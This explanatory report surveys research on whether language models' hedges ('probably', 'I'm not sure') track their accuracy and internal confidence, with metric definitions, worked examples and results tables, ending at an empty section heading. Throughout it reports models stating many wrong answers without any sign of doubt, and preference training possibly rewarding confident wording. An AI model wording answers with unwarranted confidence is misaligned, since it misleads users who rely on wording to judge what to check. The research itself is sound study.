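# Hedging language and actual accuracy in preference-trained language models

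## What hedges are and what it means for them to be calibrated

Hedging language is wording that signals a speaker's doubt about a claim, such as "I'm not sure, but", "it might be" or "probably". Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, hedge some of their answers but not others. A person who cannot check an answer often has little besides its wording to go on, and hedges help only if they are more common when the answer is wrong or the model itself is uncertain. Researchers have therefore measured both relationships. They have also studied what training a model on people's preferences between answers does to its hedging.

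*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses the capital of Mauritania as an example. A model can answer "I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott", "I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott", or just "It's Nouakchott". All three answers make the same true claim, but the hedge suggests that the reader should check it, while the assurance of certainty suggests there is no need. The plain answer doesn't signal any level of confidence, yet participants in the study relied on it about as often as on answers that professed certainty, so a model that never hedges comes across as sure every time.

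### Markers of doubt and certainty

In linguistics, an epistemic marker is a word or phrase that signals how sure a speaker is. A hedge, in the broad sense, is any marker of doubt. A strengthener is a marker of certainty, and a plain statement is an answer with no marker. Papers use these terms differently. Zhou and colleagues call hedges "weakeners", while Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, define epistemic markers as expressions of caution and indecision, which excludes strengtheners.

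*Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023) sorts markers of certainty and uncertainty by how they work, drawing on earlier work in linguistics. Approximators such as "about" loosen the claim, because "the town has about 9,000 people" is true of more towns than "the town has 9,000 people". Plausibility shields such as "I think" leave the claim unchanged but lower the speaker's commitment to it. Among markers of certainty, boosters such as "undoubtedly" assert confidence, and factive verbs, as in "we realize it's", take the truth of the claim for granted. Evidential markers indicate the source of the information and can express certainty or uncertainty, since "according to Wikipedia" lends a claim support that "I heard" does not.

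Even when people use hedges, the words don't correspond to fixed probabilities. In their survey *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which "possible" meant anything from 17% to 89%. They also note that people hedge to be polite, so someone who says "You might have misunderstood this paragraph" may have no doubt that you did.

A hedged answer, unlike a refusal, makes a claim that can be marked right or wrong. For this reason, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) leave refusals out of their scores in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* Refusals made up 1% of replies under an ordinary prompt and 10% under a prompt that asked for hedging wherever the model was uncertain, so trying to get more hedges can also produce more refusals. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues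 (2024) give the example of a doctor choosing a treatment. An answer that favours condition A but mentions B and C gives the doctor something to weigh, which a refusal does not. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) instead includes refusal among the levels of confidence. Its prompt asked for answers at five levels, the lowest of which was "complete uncertainty, reject to reply".

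Disclaimers are different from hedges. "Consult a doctor" is advice about what to do next, and it can follow a well-established fact as easily as a guess. Some stock phrases are hard to classify. When Yona and colleagues prompted for hedges, one reply gave the year of Mexico's last World Cup quarter-final after the phrase "As of my last update", which dates the claim but doesn't indicate how likely it is to be true.

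A model can also state its confidence as a number or a level when asked, such as "61%". Researchers like stated confidence because they can compare it directly with accuracy. Ulmer and colleagues collected 53 papers on verbalized uncertainty and found that most used only numbers. But a user who asks an ordinary question usually gets a sentence with no percentage, and good results for stated numbers may not carry over to the wording of that sentence.

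### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between expressed confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who studied image and document classifiers, explain it with 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8: if the network is calibrated, about 80 of them are right. To measure how far a system falls short, they use expected calibration error (ECE), which they credit to earlier work by Naeini and colleagues. One sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

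ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of answers, |Bₘ| the number in group m, acc(Bₘ) the share of that group that is correct, and conf(Bₘ) its average confidence. The formula gives zero when calibration is perfect.

A classifier outputs its confidence as a number, but measuring the calibration of wording requires first converting the words into one. Yona and colleagues define the decisiveness of a claim as the probability a reader would assign to it, judging only by the response. They used Google's Gemini Ultra to estimate this probability and checked its scores against a survey of how people interpret phrases that convey confidence or doubt. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead uses three small language models, which score sentences from 0 to 100 based on their linguistic cues, not their factual content.

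Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Readers take the wording of 60 answers to mean 90% likely to be correct, and 45 of those are right. They take the wording of the other 40 to mean 40% likely, and 24 of those are right. The confident answers are correct 75% of the time, 15 points less than readers would expect. The hedged answers are correct 60% of the time, 20 points more than readers would expect. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.17.

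Averaging over all 100 answers would have hidden this. The wording implies 70% accuracy on average, and 69 answers are right, because overconfidence in one group cancels underconfidence in the other. A model can therefore look well calibrated overall even when its hedges and strengtheners are both misleading.

Discrimination is how well expressed confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, regardless of its absolute level. In the example, the wording separates them somewhat, since 75% of the more confidently worded answers are correct, compared with 60% of the others. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has more confident wording than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC for these 100 answers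 is 0.58.

Rewording the same 100 answers, 69 right and 31 wrong, shows how one of the two properties can be present without the other. The last column of the table gives the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), where lower is better. The score combines calibration error with what *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) calls sharpness.

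| How readers take the wording | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 answers at 90%, 40 at 40% (the example) | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.238 |
| The same groups, at 75% and 60% | 0 | 0.58 | 0.209 |
| Every answer at 69% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.214 |
| The 69 right answers at 60%, the 31 wrong ones at 50% | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.188 |

A model that puts the same "probably" in front of everything can have no calibration error and still give a reader no help in deciding which answers to check. In the bottom row, the wording expresses far too little confidence in the right answers and far too much in the wrong ones, yet a reader who learned the pattern could pick out every mistake. The second row matters most for attempts at repair, because using milder words for the confident group and firmer ones for the hedged group removes all the calibration error without improving discrimination. The Brier score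 ends up only slightly better than for uniform wording. To improve discrimination, the model has to change which answers it hedges.

Distinguishing correct answers from errors is the harder task. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results for models' confidence signals and finds AUROC values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. That is well above chance, but it leaves many errors mixed in with the correct answers. In the paper's illustration, reducing the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding over half of the valid answers. A study that reports only ECE can miss this weakness. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports ECE and AUROC separately, both for the models' confidence and for that of people reading their answers.

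### From numbers to words

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, applied the idea of calibration to ordinary wording and called it "linguistic calibration". They asked BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, trivia questions and had people label its replies for correctness and expressed confidence. The bot answered about 29% of questions confidently, and only 14% of those confident answers were right. Its accuracy on all questions was 4.8%, which implies about 1% for the remaining replies. Its confident wording was therefore badly calibrated but still informative. Lin, Hilton and Evans then trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to attach a confidence to its answers to arithmetic problems, and called the result "verbalized probability". This is often counted as work on hedging, though the model gave either a number or one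 of five labels such as "low" and "medium", and meaningless names worked slightly better than those words. Band and colleagues later defined a model as linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated predictions from it.

### The facts and the model's own confidence

All of these definitions compare wording with the facts. One can also compare it with the model's intrinsic confidence, meaning the confidence implied by its behaviour. Researchers usually estimate this by asking the model the same question many times and checking how consistent the answers are. Yona and colleagues drew 20 further answers to each question and counted how many contradicted the original. They call a match between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence "faithfulness".

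They describe a model that has absorbed falsehoods from conspiracy channels. Suppose it gives the same false answer in all 20 samples. If it states that answer plainly, its wording is faithful to its confidence but misleads the reader about the world. If it hedges heavily, the wording fits the facts but misrepresents the model, which shows no sign of doubt. Wording can also fit the facts and misrepresent the model when no false beliefs are involved. Suppose a model begins every answer with "probably", readers take this to mean 70%, and 70% of the answers are right. Its hedges are perfectly calibrated to the facts. But if repeated sampling gives one constant answer on half of the questions and an even split between two answers on the other half, "probably" understates the model's confidence where the samples agree and overstates it where they split.

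One argument for making faithfulness the target is practical. Calibration to the facts requires a model to have some ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona and colleagues argue that without this ability, a calibrated model would have to hedge everything equally, whereas its intrinsic confidence is in principle always available to it. Another argument is about honesty, since Lin and colleagues concede that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person, with no such beliefs of its own. Neither argument is much help to a reader who wants to know the capital of Mauritania, because a model can faithfully report its confidence in a wrong answer. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early Anthropic paper, asks for both: an assistant should be right 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and should ideally be honest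 about its internal state.

Faithfulness also depends on whether hedges are read in their ordinary English sense or according to the model's own usage. A model might use "perhaps" exactly when its answers are most consistent. That is unfaithful in ordinary English, but a reader who knew the model's usage could still tell how consistent its answers were. Liu and Cohan test whether models have any such stable usage.

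### Where preference training comes in

A base model learns by predicting text. Developers usually fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good replies before preference training. In the best-known form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores an answer by how likely raters are to prefer it. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

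A rater judges an answer's tone along with its claim, and may not know whether the claim is true. Suppose two answers both name Nouakchott as the capital of Mauritania, but one begins "I'm not sure, maybe". The rater's choice between them depends only on wording. If raters prefer the unhedged version often enough, the reward model learns to score hedged answers lower, and the language model can raise its score by dropping "I'm not sure" from its answers, including the wrong ones. Raters who prefer caution would instead push the model to hedge answers that are nearly always right. Calibration depends on how often answers with a given wording are correct, which a single comparison does not show. Methods that train directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, can also learn the raters' preferences about wording.

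## Are hedged answers wrong more often? Measurements against the facts

In most studies, hedged answers are wrong more often than unhedged ones, as they should be if hedges work as warnings, but the difference can be small. Its size depends on how researchers prompt the models, whether the questions are multiple choice, and what counts as a hedge. When a model isn't asked to hedge, most of its wrong answers contain no hedge.

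### An early survey of deployed models

Zhou and colleagues queried nine models between June and November 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of LLaMA-2. They took 284 questions from MMLU, a test with four answer options per question, and asked every model each question with 49 prompts, for a total of 125,244 queries. One prompt contained only the question, eight asked for step-by-step reasoning, 24 asked the model to express its certainty, and 16 asked for both. To find the markers, they read through the replies, wrote text-matching rules and checked samples by hand. They repeated this six times, until the rules were right more than 90% of the time. The final list had 76 strengtheners and 105 hedges.

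When models were given only the question, 5% of their answers contained a marker. Asking for reasoning raised the share to 16%, and asking for certainty raised it to 65%. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with hedges and 25% expected from random guessing.

The wording did separate better answers from worse ones, and hedged answers were not much better than guesses. Strengtheners expressed far too much confidence, since nearly half of the answers containing them were wrong. They appeared in 17% of all wrong answers, and the study's other figures imply that hedges appeared in about the same share.

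The 21-point gap pools results from nine models. LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, two of the smaller ones, used more hedges than strengtheners, so part of the gap may come from weaker models hedging more often rather than from each model hedging its weaker answers. A person using a single model needs that model to hedge its weaker answers. Nearly all the marked answers also came from prompts that requested markers, so the 53% and 32% figures are weak evidence about the hedges that ordinary users saw.

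### Wording that nobody asked for

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied those spontaneous hedges in five newer models with publicly available weights, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. They asked 142 factual questions, each both in full and with the key reference removed. For example, a question that named Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The prompt asked for accurate and concise answers and did not mention confidence. Two raters then coded the wording of the answers by hand.

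Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2% of the time, a difference about as large as the one in the 2023 survey. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, and this share ranged from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. The AUROC was 0.56.

The incomplete questions are the more telling test, because anyone could see that something was missing. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% on the complete questions. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance. They named the person or thing they had assumed, or pointed out that the question lacked context, in only 27 of 471 answers.

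The raters at first agreed only moderately on what counted as a hedge (a kappa of 0.498, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring the column again. Their middle category combined plain statements with answers containing "likely" or "generally", so some weak hedges count as unhedged, and the share of wrong answers with no sign of doubt must be somewhat below 75.3%. The request for concise answers may also have suppressed hedges.

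There is less evidence on flagship commercial models. In *MRI-Eval*, Radau (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older Llama 3.3 70B on 1,365 questions about magnetic resonance imaging, many of them about operating one manufacturer's scanners. He removed the answer options, collected 5,460 free-text answers, and found in a secondary analysis that hedging predicted errors no better than chance (AUROC about 0.50). The test covered one narrow field. For the manufacturer-specific questions, Radau had also told the models which scanner to assume so that they wouldn't answer that it depends on the equipment, which removed one legitimate kind of hedge. Even so, this is a poor result for models that got about 40% of these questions wrong.

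### Wording on request

Asking models to hedge changes the results for some but has little effect on others. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* compared ten models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Each model answered once with no instruction about confidence and once after being told to hedge when uncertain. To score the wording, the researchers had online workers rate the confidence of sentences such as "I'd guess the answer is…" from 0 to 100, then trained a small language model to predict the ratings. Its typical error on sentences not used in training was about 7 points, compared with about 17 for GPT-5 using the decisiveness prompt from Yona and colleagues' study.

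These are the results for six of the ten models. The last column gives the AUROC when the model stated its confidence as a number.

| Model | ECE, no instruction | ECE, asked to hedge | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, asked to hedge | AUROC, stated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
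| Qwen3-235B | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

When the models were asked to hedge, discrimination improved and calibration error fell in all ten, though both changes were tiny for GPT-5. GPT-5's stated confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but its wording did not, even when it was asked to hedge. Claude Sonnet 4's scores were no better than chance, yet its requested hedges were among the best signals in the study. A good result for stated confidence therefore does not show that a model's wording is also reliable, or the reverse.

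The AUROC figures somewhat overstate how well the hedges track accuracy. The researchers counted a refusal as an answer with zero confidence, so a model can score well without hedging if it declines the questions it would have got wrong. Asking for hedges can also produce more refusals, which may account for some of the improvement. The calibration errors exclude refusals, but they depend heavily on how difficult the questions are. GPT-5-mini got about 20% of SimpleQA right and nearly 60% of the easier NQ-Open. With no instruction to hedge, its calibration error was 0.48 on SimpleQA and 0.25 on NQ-Open, while its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.54. Its wording therefore looked better calibrated on the easier questions, even though it was a worse guide to which answers were right.

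Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*. They compiled a table of 115 phrases from psychology studies, with a value for each phrase based on an average of 336 human ratings. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 the list of phrases and five worked examples, then used the table to score the phrases in the models' answers. The scores predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, where the score fell below chance. For GPT-4o on SciQ, a set of science questions, the scores also beat two standard measures of uncertainty, one computed from the model's word probabilities and one from repeated sampling. Ordinary human readings of the phrases were therefore informative about correctness in most of these tests, although the models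 were choosing from a list that ordinary users do not supply.

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, report the clearest ordering of all. Their system answers questions from a set of retrieved facts, some of which they had deleted or falsified, and from notes of what the model itself knows. Each reply has a part that begins "As far as I know". The authors sorted these claims by their wording:

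| Wording of the claim | Qwen3.5-35B: claims | Qwen3.5-35B: right | Llama-3.1-8B: claims | Llama-3.1-8B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 626 | 79.9% | 1,025 | 70.9% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 120 | 41.7% | 484 | 51.2% |
| "not sure", "possibly" | 99 | 28.3% | 237 | 30.0% |
| No hedge word | 1,758 | 58.7% | 712 | 61.1% |

In both models, accuracy falls at every step down in confidence. But the hedges came from a separate trained component rather than from the models themselves. It estimated how reliable each note was and attached one of three phrases to it, and the prompt told the model to match that phrase in its reply. The table shows that a model can put a good confidence signal into words when it receives one, but also that the signal is easily lost. Qwen left out the hedge words in about two-thirds of its claims despite the instruction.

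Training on text that contains markers can also make them informative. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained on synthetic reasoning that flags individual claims as confident or uncertain. In models above roughly 300 million parameters, the final text was less accurate when most of the flags in the reasoning were uncertain. In a model with 56 million parameters, the flags did not predict accuracy. These flags appear in the reasoning before the answer, and the answer's wording may not reflect them.

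### Whether a phrase keeps its accuracy on new questions

A reader can learn what a model means by a phrase such as "fairly certain" only if answers with that phrase are right about equally often in every subject. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested whether such learning would help. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and several sizes of Qwen2.5, to use such phrases, or markers, when answering seven sets of questions, ranging from common sense to medicine and law. For each model and dataset, they recorded how often answers with a given marker were right, and used that share as the marker's confidence value on further questions.

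On new questions from the same dataset, these values had an average calibration error of 8.2 percentage points. On the other datasets the error was 17.7 points, slightly worse than the 16.6 points for asking the models for a number. The ranking of the markers also changed from one dataset to another. The average rank correlation between datasets was 0.21, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. It stayed about as low when Liu and colleagues kept only markers that occurred at least 100 times, so rare phrases do not explain the low correlation.

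The low calibration error within a dataset is weak evidence that the markers separate right answers from wrong ones. Most markers had similar accuracy within a dataset, and each marker's accuracy rose and fell with the model's accuracy on the whole dataset.

More accurate models used markers more consistently across datasets. GPT-4o's calibration error rose from 8.6 points within a dataset to 11.8 across datasets, a much smaller rise than for most of the other models. This is only weak evidence that capability helps, because there were just seven models, two of them from the same OpenAI family and three from the same Qwen family. It is also hard to reconcile with GPT-5's results on SimpleQA.

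### Answer options and word lists

Multiple-choice questions distort these measurements by raising accuracy without changing what the model could have told a user who offers no options. In Radau's test, GPT-5.4 got 97.1% of questions right with options and 60.3% without them, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 96.6% to 61.1%. On questions about operating the scanners, scores dropped from around 90% to between 14% and 30%. Some of the options gave the answer away by their length, since in 85% of the items the correct one was at least 30% longer than the average wrong one. An unhedged answer that looks well justified with options would be seriously overconfident without them, which is how users usually ask.

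The other distortion affects hedged answers. Suppose a model hedges exactly when it is guessing blindly. Without options, almost all its hedged answers are wrong. With four options, a quarter are right by luck, and with a yes-or-no question half are, so perfectly placed hedges look less informative than they are. The 32% accuracy of hedged answers in the 2023 survey should therefore be compared with the accuracy expected from guessing. The same applies to a result from Liu and colleagues, who found markers with an accuracy below 10% in only 4 of 49 combinations of model and dataset and took this as a failure to express strong doubt. Six of their seven datasets offer between two and five possible answers, so a model that guessed blindly and admitted it would still have been right at least 20% of the time on those.

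The method of finding hedges introduces errors. A word list can count "patients might feel dizzy" as a hedge when the answer is firmly stating a known side effect, and a careless rule will count "I'm not certain" as an expression of certainty. If such mistakes are unrelated to correctness, they shrink the measured accuracy gap between the groups. If a tenth of the answers in each of two groups belonged in the other, a true gap of 26 points would be measured as 21. Hedges missing from the list are counted as plain statements, which makes models look more reluctant to hedge than they are. Liu and Cohan instead had a language model extract the markers and told it to ignore phrases that mention dates or historical records. This catches unusual hedges but still requires a decision about borderline phrases. Hand coding has the same problem, as the first round of disagreement in *Wrong with Confidence*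 shows.

### Missing hedges and misplaced ones

A low AUROC can mean that a model hedges wrong answers too rarely or right answers too often. The data from Sadi and colleagues point mainly to the first problem. Their percentages correspond to roughly 1,170 answers, of which about 520 were wrong. About 130 of the wrong answers and 70 of the right ones contained a hedge. A reader who checked only these 200 hedged answers would have found an error in nearly two-thirds of them but missed three-quarters of all the errors.

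When an answer is either hedged or not, the AUROC depends only on how often each kind of answer gets a hedge:

AUROC = ½ + (h_wrong − h_right) / 2

Here h_wrong is the share of wrong answers that were hedged, and h_right is the share of right answers that were hedged. In this study they were 24.7% and 11.1%, which gives 0.57, close to the reported 0.56 for the three-level coding. If the models had never hedged a right answer, the result would have risen only to 0.62. If they had hedged every wrong answer and still hedged 11.1% of the right ones, it would have been 0.94. At this rate of hedging, the result is low mainly because most wrong answers had no hedge. The 70 hedges on right answers are also not all mistakes, because "I think" should precede a right answer fairly often.

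The second scenario assumes that a model can recognise its wrong answers, which no model in these studies can do fully. If a model just hedged more on everything, both shares would rise and the AUROC would not change. Still, the SimpleQA results suggest some room for improvement. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 0.62 to 0.82 with one added instruction, and GPT-5's numbers contained information that its sentences left out, so both models had a usable signal about their errors that their ordinary answers did not convey.

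When a model hedges often, misplaced confidence can become a larger problem than missing hedges. In Pham Van and Tran's results, about 73% of Qwen's wrong claims had no hedge word and 13% came with an expression of confidence. Llama used the supplied phrases much more often. Only 28% of its wrong claims had no hedge word, but 31% came with "I am confident" or a similar phrase.

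## Do hedges reflect the model's own confidence?

The evidence so far suggests that a model's hedges match its own confidence only loosely. This is a separate question from accuracy, since hedges could match a model's confidence and still be a poor guide to the facts. When researchers ask models to hedge, the models hedge some answers they would repeat every time and plainly state others they would contradict if asked again. Readers can learn something about a model's confidence from whether it hedges, but little from which hedge it chooses. The usual score for this match is easy to misread because wording chosen without regard to confidence can score well.

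### How researchers score the match

Yona and colleagues turn their 20 repeated samples into a confidence score. A judge model, Gemini Ultra, decides whether each new answer contradicts the original claim A:

conf(A) = 1 − (number of sampled answers that contradict A) / 20

If a model answers that Barack Obama was born in 1961 and three of the 20 further answers give another year, its confidence is 0.85. An answer of "August 4, 1961" doesn't lower the score, because the method counts contradictions instead of requiring identical meanings. Vague answers can therefore look confident, since they contain less to contradict. On 100 examples, the judge's scores correlated at 0.97 with scores based on the researchers' labels.

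The same judge scores decisiveness, also from 0 to 1. Faithfulness is one minus the average gap between the two numbers, taken over the n claims in the reply:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |dec(Aᵢ) − conf(Aᵢ)|

Suppose a reply says that Obama was a US president and adds, "I'm not sure, but I think he was born in 1961." The first claim has a decisiveness of 1 and a confidence of 1. The second has a decisiveness of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.9, because two of the 20 samples gave another year. The gaps are 0 and 0.4, which average 0.2, so the reply scores 0.8. Without the hedge, the second gap would have been 0.1 and the score 0.95. A missing hedge lowers the score in the same way as a needless one.

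A model's average faithfulness over all its answers depends heavily on how often it is confident. Suppose a model never hedges, and its confidence is 0.95 in 91 of 100 answers and 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.85 in the other nine. Its average faithfulness is 0.905, which is high even though the model stated every claim equally flatly, including one that 19 of 20 samples contradicted. Yona and colleagues therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten groups by confidence, average faithfulness within each group, and then average the ten results with equal weight. The same model has a cMFG of 0.50.

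### Testing the metric

Yona and colleagues take 0.5 as the baseline score for wording unrelated to the model's confidence. They say a model scores 0.5 if it always answers decisively or if it picks its level of decisiveness at random. The first strategy does score 0.5, but the second does so only if the random choice is a coin flip between complete certainty and complete doubt. Other strategies that ignore confidence score higher. The scores in this table were calculated for this report from the formula, assuming that confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and are not published results.

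| How the model words its answers | Relation to confidence | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer at decisiveness 1 | None | 0.50 |
| Coin flip between 0 and 1 | None | 0.50 |
| Level drawn evenly at random from 0 to 1 | None | 0.67 |
| Every answer at 0.7 | None | 0.71 |
| Every answer at 0.5 | None | 0.75 |
| Falls from 0.6 to 0.4 as confidence rises from 0 to 1 | Backwards | 0.70 |
| Rises from 0.8 to 1 as confidence rises from 0 to 1 | Perfect order, far too decisive | 0.60 |
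| 0.3 when confidence is below 0.5, otherwise 1 | Coarse but sensible | 0.81 |

When every answer has the same decisiveness d, the score is

cMFG = 1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2

This is 0.50 at d = 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.75 at d = 0.5. Any other way of ignoring confidence amounts to a mixture of such levels, so it also scores between 0.50 and 0.75. A model that scores above 0.75 must therefore be adjusting its wording to its confidence, at least on average. A score between 0.50 and 0.75 doesn't show whether a model does this. A model could score 0.70 while hedging slightly more when it is more confident, and another whose wording always gets stronger as its confidence rises could score only 0.60 because all its wording is too strong.

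Like ECE, cMFG is sensitive to how decisive the wording is overall, so a model can raise its score by hedging everything. Checking whether the hedges fall on the less consistent answers requires a second measure, such as the correlation between decisiveness and confidence. The equal weighting also adds some noise, because a group with a handful of low-confidence answers counts as much as one with hundreds of high-confidence answers.

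### Scores from 2024 onwards

Yona and colleagues tested five models that are now several generations old: three sizes of Gemini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The test used 932 questions each from PopQA, which covers many obscure people and works, and Natural Questions, which consists of real users' queries. Under an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and their scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. Hedging was warranted, since the highest average confidence on PopQA was only about 0.8.

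An instruction to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score to 0.70 on PopQA, the best result in the study. The same model scored 0.59 on Natural Questions, and the other four models scored between 0.51 and 0.58 on both datasets. Adding four worked examples tailored to each model raised GPT-4 Turbo's PopQA score from 0.58 to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra's to 0.53. Yona and colleagues also told the models to give a less specific answer when unsure of the details, but scores stayed near 0.5.

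A model that put "probably" in front of every answer would score 0.71 if readers took the word to mean 70%, so Gemini Ultra's 0.70 does not show that its hedges followed its confidence. The researchers' plots of decisiveness against confidence for two of the best-scoring combinations are better evidence, and they show a weak correlation. The problem with the baseline does not undermine the researchers' conclusion that models could not hedge faithfully. If anything, it strengthens that conclusion, because some of the gains over 0.5 that they credited to prompting may have come from blanket hedging.

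Asking for hedges also changed some of the answers. In one example, the ordinary prompt produced an unhedged statement that Harold Pinter wrote the film *The Dress*, while the prompt with worked examples produced "probably Alex van Warmerdam". A comparison between prompts can therefore involve different claims as well as different wording.

Yona's later paper with Mor Geva and Yossi Matias, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (May 2026), reports that current models score 0.5 to 0.7 on the metric and concludes that their wording is only weakly aligned with their confidence. Wording unrelated to confidence can score anywhere in that range, so the range is equally compatible with no alignment or with hedges that are correctly ordered by confidence but consistently too mild. The paper gives the range in a summary of the metric and doesn't break it down by model.

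### Reading hedges by the model's own usage

Those scores are based on the assumption that a hedge means what an English speaker would take it to mean. Liu and Cohan dropped that assumption in a study published in May 2026 and defined each marker by how the model uses it. If "I think" appears in 40 sentences and the model's average confidence in them is 0.8, then "I think" means 0.8 for that model on that task. They call this value marker internal confidence.

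Liu and Cohan computed these values for 13 models, ranging from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. They prompted the models to give short answers, with at most one marker per sentence when uncertain. They kept only markers that appeared at least ten times and counted the absence of a hedge as a separate marker.

On new questions from the same dataset, a marker's value differed from the model's actual confidence by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. On a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Someone who had learned how much confidence GPT-5 expresses with a phrase on one kind of question would therefore misjudge its confidence substantially on another. Liu, Zong and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave markers values based on accuracy.

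Part of the drift comes from differences in question difficulty. In eight of the 13 models, the correlation between a marker's value on a dataset and the model's accuracy there was at least 0.6, so the same phrase tends to go with higher confidence on easy material than on hard.

The markers' values also sat close together. Within a dataset, their standard deviation was between 8% and 29% of their mean, or 0.06 to 0.23 for markers averaging 0.8. Liu and Cohan argue that uniform confidence doesn't explain this, since the models' confidence within a task generally ran from 0 to 1. That range is only partial evidence, because a few extreme answers can produce it even when most of the rest cluster near the top. In the larger models, the markers' values formed several separate peaks, which suggests that these models use many different markers to express a few coarse levels of confidence.

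A narrow spread also makes the transfer errors look better than they are. If all markers mean nearly the same thing, their values carry over easily to new questions, but a reader learns very little from them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors, 0.08 within a task and 0.12 across tasks, but it also tied for the narrowest spread and had the least consistent ranking of markers.

In 11 of the 13 models, the markers ranked similarly across datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.68 or higher. Much of this agreement came from plain statements, which count as one marker and usually rank near the top. The table shows how the correlation changed in five models when Liu and Cohan removed plain statements.

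| Model | Error, same task | Error, other tasks | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Qwen3-1.7B is an exception, and nothing in the study explains it. In the other four models, only the distinction between hedging and not hedging is reliable. A reader of Qwen3-32B's answers would learn something about its confidence from whether it hedges, but could not rely on "likely" to indicate more confidence than "possibly" in every subject.

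Liu and Cohan also compared the markers with their ordinary English readings and found that, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-32B, the gap grew as the model's confidence rose. Wording can hardly overstate confidence already close to 1, so large gaps there must come from hedges on answers the model gives nearly every time. The 2024 models failed by leaving hedges out under an ordinary prompt, but with a standing request to hedge, unnecessary hedges become a large part of the problem.

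Earlier work had raised cMFG by telling models in the prompt that they were good at sensing their own uncertainty. When Liu and Cohan gave four models a prompt of this kind, the markers' values moved closer together in all four. In Llama 3.1 8B, the spread fell from 29% to 13% of the mean. If such a prompt improves cMFG, it apparently does so without making the hedges more distinct in meaning.

### Models that reason before answering

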